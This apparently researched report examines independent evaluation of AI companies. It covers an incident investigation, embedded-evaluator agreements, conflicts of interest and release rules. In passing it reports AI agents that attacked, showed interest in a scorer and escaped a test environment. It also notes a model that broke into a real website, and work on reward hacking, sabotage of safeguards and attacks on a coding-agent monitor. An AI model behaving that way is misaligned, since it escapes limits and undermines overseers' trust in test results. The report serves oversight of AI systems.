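The message counts are more reliable than the explanations of why the agents attacked. A simple program can count messages, so poor judgement by an AI agent helping the investigators matters little there. Explaining the attacks requires interpreting what the attacking agents wrote, and a mistaken summary could easily mislead the investigators. Reviewers who use AI agents to interpret records can estimate their error rate by reading a random sample of the records themselves, just as they would regrade a sample of marks.

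The investigators were reconstructing an incident rather than checking a score. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the material they examined as internal records and does not mention evaluation code. Reviewing the code would also have been useful, since the agents were apparently interested in the scorer and had escaped from the test environment.

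### The dismissal of three employees

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. On 8 October 2026, he and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and Balesni had also helped investigate the attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account in full.

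Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated grounds a pretext. Wang warned that the remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a very different account. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In the same statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI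 Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to METR can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against a critic. Most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, according to thezvi, but those outsiders had not seen OpenAI's evidence.

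The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI kept working with METR and signed a new agreement with it in November. But the dispute could make reviews less effective. In 2025, METR learned about the pressure on Anthropic's chains of thought because staff answered a follow-up question candidly. An employee who does not know what counts as a leak may decide it is safer to say nothing. Written rules about what staff may tell a reviewer would protect employees and make real violations easier to prove.

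### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October 2026, a week after the researchers went public, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun to receive access similar to its own staff's. CNA reports that they have company computers, office space, and internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier study a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute them in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first, though Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access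 after the current review. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

These terms, which followed a difficult negotiation, give METR considerably more independence than it had in the spring, when Anthropic could veto its reviews. Earlier in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that companies allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and let reviewers disclose any limits on access.

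NDTV reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while CNA describes similar items as grounds for redaction. Reviewing a grader or an analysis script would rarely require any of them. Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can presumably access the evaluation code, so METR probably can too, but neither outlet mentions code specifically.

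OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company had previously used methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how OpenAI evaluates and interprets risk. The new assessors can receive "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data", and access to monitoring systems, technical documents and researchers. That would be enough for most of the checks a code reviewer needs to make. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers only "some" of the resources its researchers have, depending on what each assessment requires.

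The agreements differ a great deal in detail.

| Assessor | Team and time | Code and test material | Staff interviews | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; length not announced | Systems comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | METR proposed private interviews; final terms not reported | METR publishes without approval; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
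| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | Employees on an approved list; Apollo can ask for others | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
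| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | "Agreed access", for two assessments of alignment and monitoring | Not announced | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not announced | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's work comes closest to a review of evaluation code. Its staff will examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the staff will see many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and can also use their own tools and tests. They could use the transcripts to recalculate a score or regrade a sample. The announcement does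 not say whether they can read the harness and the grader.

OpenAI chooses which evaluations Transluce sees, so it could leave out a weak one. Transluce can ask for more and will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, but Transluce may not know that a particular evaluation exists and so may not ask for it. OpenAI could easily fix this by giving Transluce a complete list of its alignment tests, even without their contents.

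The restriction on internal-only models is more serious, because a company's most capable model may be one that it uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but cannot publish any results about it. The full findings, including any that it cannot publish, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee if OpenAI's executives do not settle them.

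Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will receive OpenAI's evaluation results and the means to run its own evaluations, so it can replicate a finding even if it does not review the code behind it.

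Apollo's interviews are also subject to an unusual rule, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish something an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule could stop a reviewer from publishing an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives OpenAI influence over testimony it might not like, which the reviewer can get around only by finding other evidence. Access to code and logs is valuable here because a reviewer can use them to confirm an employee's account without the company's help.

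### The argument over Altman's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, with "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might learn of a problem nobody had thought to mention. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

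Korbak made a similar criticism after his dismissal. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly, and said auditors needed real employee-level access rather than a contract for a specific job. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could decide much of what the assessors investigated and set different terms for each of them. It also noted that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR's October proposal, which called for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the point about METR's scope comes from OpenAI's own announcement.

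OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

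The critics are right about the pledge as Altman worded it. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. A six-week pilot could still be a reasonable first step, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. thezvi largely agrees, welcoming the choice of assessors but insisting that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised.

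Access to Slack may matter less for a review of evaluation code than the critics suggest. A reviewer needs the grader and its transcripts to find out that the grader is broken, but doesn't need staff messages. Slack would be more useful for finding out which tests the company ran and then dropped. Private conversations with staff could also help with that, so limiting reviewers to an approved list of employees is a real limitation.

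The OpenAI pilots are too new to show how these terms work in practice. Transluce's staff start in early December, so their six weeks will not end before January 2027, and Apollo's four months will run until at least March. Anthropic treats METR's 11-week assessment as separate from its embedded evaluator programme, so METR's first report under the October terms will better indicate whether a team with an employee's access will also examine the code.

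## Conflicts of interest

METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but it needs AI companies to let it test unreleased models. Faculty, which is also evaluating Anthropic from the inside, belongs to Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money from Anthropic's products. Both have a conflict of interest because they could gain or lose something depending on what they conclude.

A conflict of interest does not prove that a reviewer has been unfair, and a company's own staff have a larger conflict than outside reviewers do. NTIA, a US government agency, warns in *Independent evaluations* that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves, and that pressure to open up to outsiders could make internal reviews less rigorous.

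Reviewing evaluation code involves many judgement calls, so a biased reviewer could skew the findings without lying. In the hacking example, the score was 44% or 48.9% depending on how the reviewer treated 20 crashed runs, and either choice was easy to defend.

### Payment by the reviewed company

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client, even if the fee for the current one is fixed. The best evidence that this changes results comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories with the state's pollution regulator. In a control group of 240, the factory still chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, the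 researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned the auditors at random.
2. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, well above the usual market price.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people.

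The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. AI evaluators also have public reputations to protect, which most of the Gujarat auditors did not, so the control group's figures are a poor guide to how often AI reviewers would mislead. But the third change would be easy to copy. A second reviewer could regrade a random sample of the transcripts the first reviewer had marked, and the first would know about this check in advance.

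AI evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment for their work. METR refuses it, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, while Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge a fair market price. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses work where the payment depends on the outcome. This rule is sensible, but the hope of another contract could still influence an evaluator.

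Refusing payment also limits an evaluator. If it relies on donations, it has to spend time raising money and can grow only as fast as its donors allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need "a viable business model". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

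### The company's choice of reviewer

A company that chooses its reviewer can get a lenient verdict even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of missing a certain fault, and the company quietly asks three of them and publishes only the most favourable review. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent:

chance that at least one misses the fault = 1 − (2/3)³ = 70%

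The GAO's test of review boards shows how a company could shop for a lenient reviewer. Two of the three real boards would not approve the fake device, but the third did. A real company could have used that approval and said nothing about the other two boards. In 2002, the Food and Drug Administration considered making companies tell each new board about earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006 after finding little sign that companies were shopping for lenient boards, but this is hard to detect when companies do not have to disclose earlier reviews.

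Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* see this as a threat to independence. OpenAI can also approve the members of some assessors' teams, as Mother Jones points out. OpenAI may have good security reasons for this, but it could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

Companies could easily reduce the problem by publishing a list of every reviewer they approached and every person they rejected, with the reasons for each rejection. A company could still start with the reviewer it expected to be most lenient, unless someone else chose the reviewer or the choice was random.

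### Dependence on continued access

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still have a conflict of interest, because it could lose access to the developer's unreleased models. METR's list of evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 includes 12 done in partnership with the developer and 3 done without the developer's involvement. Those 3 all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which anyone can download. METR could not have tested an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic without permission.

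Companies also give METR free use of their models, which is valuable because testing AI agents is expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to evaluate on a single benchmark. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

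The investigation at OpenAI gives the clearest evidence that this affects what reviewers write. METR and Redwood Research said that when making judgement calls about drafting, editing and redacting the report, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They also edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The disclosure was honest, but readers cannot tell how the report would have read if the reviewers had not considered future invitations.

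Dependence can also make a reviewer accept poor conditions. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days, although AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then received only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

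Evaluators who criticise a company do not always lose access to it. METR sharply criticised Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026, and by October it had more access to Anthropic than before. A company that wants the public to trust its models may benefit more from a critical reviewer than from a friendly one. But the company can change its mind, so an evaluator cannot rely on its continued goodwill.

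Companies and evaluators have discussed a rule that could make reviewers more dependent on the companies they review. To protect trade secrets, it would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A reviewer would then have no other embedded work if that company ended the arrangement. The rule could apply to individuals rather than whole organisations, so that METR, for instance, could keep separate teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

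### Other business with the company

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. An Andersen partner, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron collapsed that December after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

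The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office that did the work. A client can strongly influence the people doing a review even if it accounts for little of their firm's revenue.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It restricts the ties between auditors and companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States:

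- An auditor may not sell a client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing its financial computer systems.
- Independent directors, not managers, hire the auditor and set its pay.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.

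The company still pays its auditor. The Act also created a public board to inspect auditors, and listed companies pay for it through a compulsory fee.

Researchers disagree about whether the ban on other services was necessary. A scandal like Enron shows that a conflict of interest can do harm, but not how often it does. Romano (2005) reviewed the research in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* and found that most studies showed no link between consulting work and worse audits. However, these studies mostly used indirect signs of audit quality, whereas the Gujarat researchers could check the auditors' readings against the plants' actual emissions.

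Accenture, which began as Arthur Andersen's consulting business, is a useful comparison. In December 2025, it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, an Accenture subsidiary, in charge of the evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, the report could hurt sales of a product that Accenture promotes.

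NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not mention this conflict. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical". He is right, but the parent company's interest remains even if the evaluator is independent and transparent.

US rules for auditors would probably forbid such a relationship. They bar an accounting firm from a direct business relationship with a company it audits, except as an ordinary customer. In 2004, a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months because it had done joint business with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by choosing another evaluator, or Accenture could have left the joint group. A promise to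 keep Faculty's staff apart from Accenture's sales teams would help less, because both report to the same owners.

### Equity and shared funders

A reviewer who owns part of a company benefits when its value rises. If the company or its investors own part of the reviewer, that ownership can give them influence over the reviewer's staff.

Goodfire, which makes tools for examining how models work internally, has several such ties. In February 2026, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). That summer, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, as The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported. The companies did not reach a deal, and in November OpenAI named Goodfire one of its four assessors.

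A start-up that might receive an offer at four times its valuation has a reason to please the buyer. thezvi relays the report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down and tells readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers, according to a Chinese summary of the report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Every large developer is therefore a possible customer.

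Goodfire also has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which invested $1 million in it in 2025. Three investors in Goodfire's February round (Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt) have also invested in Anthropic. Anthropic and these investors could gain if Goodfire's findings embarrassed OpenAI. There is no sign that any of them has tried to influence its work. The incentives partly oppose each other, but they cannot be assumed to cancel out because outsiders cannot tell which is stronger.

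The simplest answer is not to count Goodfire's work as a review. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work. It may still be very useful, but OpenAI could describe Goodfire as a supplier and have someone else judge its safeguards.

Some companies rank AI models while selling data to the developers that train them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warns that this can bias evaluations even when the evaluator acts in good faith. One of its examples is Scale AI, which published rankings of models. Meta became Scale's largest shareholder in 2025 by buying 49% of the company, so Scale would have been ranking Meta's models against those of Meta's competitors.

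Shared funders create a weaker version of the same problem. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has funded Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Epoch AI. A charity might soften a report to avoid annoying a donor, even if the donor never mentions it. No public evidence shows that this has happened, and many of these groups would have struggled to start without such donors.

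Apollo Research accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. As worded, this rule would allow an investment from a fund that owns shares in OpenAI. The gap may matter more now that Apollo is leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders.

For individuals, the usual remedy is to disclose the interest and step aside. Apollo requires staff with a financial interest in a company to stay out of its evaluation. Medical review boards have similar rules, but members do not always follow them. *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry* (Campbell, Weissman and colleagues, 2006) surveyed board members at 100 academic institutions and found that 36% had some tie to industry in the past year, such as consulting work or research funding. About 15% had seen their board receive a study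 from a company they had a tie to, or from one of its competitors.

Of those members, only 58% always told a board official about the tie, and 23% never did. About 19% always voted on the study anyway. A follow-up survey in 2014 found that around 80% of members with a conflict always disclosed it, so disclosure can improve. Most members in the first survey thought industry ties had never improperly affected a colleague's decisions. They may have been right, but this kind of bias is hard to notice in a colleague.

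A board for evaluation code should therefore not rely on members to remember their conflicts. It could keep a list of each member's shares, clients and recent employers, and publish the relevant entries with the verdict. An administrator could check the list before assigning a review. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly proposes that evaluators signal possible conflicts when they report results.

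### Staff who change sides

Many people who can review an AI company have worked for one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that during talks about buying Goodfire, Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at the start-up. Former employees may go easy on old friends or be harder on a company they left unhappily. They may still own shares in their former employer, which are difficult to sell while the company is private.

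A reviewer who wants a job at the company has a more direct conflict. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated gave those companies more favourable ratings in their last months at the agency. But *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts who later moved to investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues. The hope of a new job can encourage reviewers to do good work if the employer values skill, but it can also encourage them to flatter an employer that wants a favour.

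Personal ties are harder to regulate than employment. METR shares a research centre in Berkeley with some AI company employees, and it has disclosed that some people directly involved in one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. It recently adopted a policy of weighing a person's skills against their possible bias. This is a reasonable compromise for a small field, but it leaves METR to judge its own staff. An outside board member could decide the difficult cases.

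### Reviewers who judge tests they built

People tend to overlook their own mistakes, and a reviewer who built the test under review also has a reputation to protect. This is why Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from keeping the books they audit.

Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had passed 2%, and Epoch disclosed the funding the same day. It then emerged that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the answers. Several mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known this.

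Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said a contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The model, the amount of computing and the set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's own test, so the gap between the two scores does not prove that OpenAI cheated, but the secrecy made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

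Epoch has since withheld the answers to some problems, so it can compare a model's scores on those problems and on the rest. It also found and published the errors in its own benchmark in 2026. A benchmark's builders can be good at finding its faults because they know it well, but an outsider should check whether they have found them all.

Cybersecurity tests that give models internet access raise the same issue. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, said its customers' disclosures all came from one fault in one of its scenarios. In one case, an invented target had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Irregular repaired the fault and told the affected parties. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* calls this the right response but points out that customers depend heavily on the vendor's infrastructure.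 It argues that every test should leave a record of the version and configuration that ran. With such records, an outsider could independently confirm that only one scenario was faulty.

Apollo Research could face a mild form of this conflict at OpenAI. Its *Reducing the risk* describes a pilot in September 2026 in which Apollo attacked an OpenAI system that monitors coding agents, then worked with OpenAI to repair the weaknesses. Apollo's embedded assessment also covers monitoring, so if it examines the same system, Apollo will partly be judging repairs it helped make. Apollo also develops a monitoring tool, Watcher, which could one day compete with the systems Apollo reviews.

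### Reviewers who distrust the company

Reviewers can also be biased against a company. Many AI evaluators entered the field because they fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes evaluations as a favourite project of people who want to prevent extinction. Someone with that fear might treat an ambiguous transcript as a sign of danger, or stop looking for faults once the score goes up. An alarming finding also attracts more press and donations than a dull one.

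Experiments in other fields suggest this worry is reasonable. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper that had the same method but different results. They rated the method as worse when the results contradicted their own views.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) asked more than 100 experts to assess the same offenders' files, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. On average, the prosecution group judged the offenders more dangerous. The difference was larger on a test that required more judgement than on one with stricter scoring rules. The experts had no stake in the cases beyond their fee, so simply belonging to a side was enough to affect their assessments.

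The public record does not suggest that AI evaluators are generally hostile to AI companies. METR repeatedly agreed that the risks from Anthropic's models were very low, and dropped objections when the company fixed its reports. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, whose writer shares the fear that AI could cause human extinction, makes the opposite complaint, that evaluators have ended up helping AI companies.

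Blind marking would reduce bias both for and against the company. Reviewers cannot easily steer the score if the board approves the marking rules before the run and the expert who regrades attempts does not know the company's marks or the threshold. The company should also be able to correct factual errors in a draft, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but not to change the conclusions.

A board could include one reviewer whom the company considers fair and one whom its critics trust, and publish any disagreement between them. It should not exclude everyone with strong views about AI risk, since people with no opinion on the subject have rarely studied it.

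### Four sets of rules

Anthropic, Apollo, Brundage and colleagues, and a group of evaluators have proposed rules for independence. The evaluators set out theirs in a September 2026 open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton.

| Source | Money and other business | People and control of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pays Accenture; is discussing pilots with nonprofits that use their own funds | Established evaluators control their methods and conclusions; Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new ones |
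| Apollo | Market-rate fee that never depends on the result; no other grants or investments from the company | Staff with a financial interest stay out; Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its results |
| Open letter | Embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company | Evaluators control their findings, have broad access and are protected from retaliation |
| Brundage and colleagues | Compulsory disclosure of financial ties; urgent study of other ways to pay auditors | Standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors; cooling-off periods in both directions |

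The letter has the strictest rule on other business, and Accenture would probably fail it. Apollo's rules are practical because an evaluator can adopt them without waiting for anyone else, but they still let the company choose and pay the evaluator. Anthropic's approach gives trusted evaluators a lot of freedom but gives the least to new ones, whose independence the public has had the least chance to judge.

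Brundage and colleagues come closest to dealing with the causes of conflicts of interest, because their rules cover auditors' pay, selection and employment. The main weakness of these rules is that someone has to enforce them, and the paper calls for credible oversight of auditors.

### Breaking the link between company and reviewer

A pooled fund would copy part of the Gujarat experiment. Companies would pay into it according to their size, and an independent body would use it to hire reviewers. Brundage and colleagues suggest $1 million for a moderate audit. At that price, the fund would need $24 million a year to review four models from each of the six companies that signed the White House accord. By comparison, Anthropic's planned investment in AI safety with Accenture is at least $200 million a year.

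Control over the funding is a bigger obstacle than the amount, because a company could threaten to stop paying if it disliked a verdict. The Frontier Model Forum helped launch a pooled AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from four companies and several donors. The fund pays for research, and joining was voluntary. A fund for reviews would need long-term commitments or a compulsory fee like the one that funds inspections of US auditors.

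Random assignment would prevent companies from shopping for reviewers, but it requires a pool of suitable ones. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Very few of them can judge a test of biological weapons skills. If a company has two candidates and one has a conflict, the choice can't be random. If the reviewer changed every time, each new one would also have to learn the company's systems, and the company would have to trust many more people with its secrets. Assigning a reviewer for two or three years, then drawing another, would waste less of that knowledge.

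Cooling-off periods reduce the pool of reviewers further. Suppose 100 people in the world could review a certain hacking test (an invented figure). If 40 of them had worked for the company or a competitor in the past two years, and 20 more had shares or close friends there, 40 would remain, and most would already have other jobs. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on the safety of both nuclear plants and AI, told NPR that qualified people will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. A long ban on returning to industry might also stop engineers from becoming reviewers. A one-year ban on reviewing a former employer, or joining a company just reviewed, would be a better start than a ban on the whole industry.

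A publicly funded reviewer doesn't need to please a client or a donor. The UK AI Security Institute pays its staff from taxes and has tested models from several companies. But companies give it access voluntarily, so it depends on their goodwill much as METR does. The British government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and wants AI companies to invest in the country. Governments usually pay engineers far less than AI companies do, so a public reviewer may lose people it trained to the companies they reviewed.

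The shortage of independent reviewers is less severe for code than for other parts of a review. Undergraduates already check economists' code at Cornell, and engineers from banking or aviation who have never worked in AI could recompute scores, look for missing runs and test a grader on empty files. There could be enough such people to assign reviewers at random and apply strict conflict rules. A few specialists with ties to the company could still explain the biology or the hacking, but they would disclose their interests and would not vote on the verdict.

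## Who could delay or block a release

A reviewer who proves that a company's score is wrong cannot delay or block the release unless a law, a contract or the company's own rules give the reviewer that power. As of November 2026, neither US nor EU law requires a company to get outside approval of its evaluation code before releasing a model.

### Gates, audits and opinions

Under a gate, the company cannot release the model until a reviewer approves it, as a researcher cannot begin a study on people without a review board's approval. An audit after the fact checks whether the company followed the rules, and a bad result may lead to a fine. A published opinion, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, has no automatic consequence, though it may influence customers, investors or the company's staff.

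A government may also have the power to order a company to withdraw a model. Such a stop order can be as powerful as a gate, but if nobody acts, the model stays on sale, whereas a gate would keep it off the market.

In the hacking example, the company reported 44%, below its threshold of 50%. Suppose a full recheck gives 52%. Under a gate, the company would have to add the promised safeguards before launching. With a yearly audit, it could launch at once and might hear about the mistake months later. If the reviewer could only publish an opinion, the company could launch anyway and publish a reply.

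### What current rules allow

No rule in this table makes a release wait for a review of evaluation code.

| Rule and status | Who is covered | What a reviewer may inspect | Timing | Effect and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92; enforcement powers began 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The model, by means "including source code" | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | Possible stop order; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
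| EU Code of Practice; published July 2025, voluntary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The model, through the evaluators' own tests | Generally before release | Opinion; no penalty of its own |
| Illinois SB 315; signed 6 July 2026 | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Yearly from 2028 | Audit; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
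| New York RAISE Act; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies as in Illinois | Nothing, since it requires no outside audit | None | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking reporting rules |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; signed 9 September 2026 | Auditors | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whenever a company hires an auditor | Voluntary audit; an auditor can lose its state designation |
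| White House accord; signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Whatever each company agrees with its auditor | Not fixed | Report to a board committee; no penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925); introduced 23 July 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, with duties that depend on size | To be settled if it passes | Ongoing assessments | Proposed audits; no penalty in force |

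The European Commission has the strongest power to delay or block a release. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's documents do not settle whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 allows the Commission to demand safeguards, and it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

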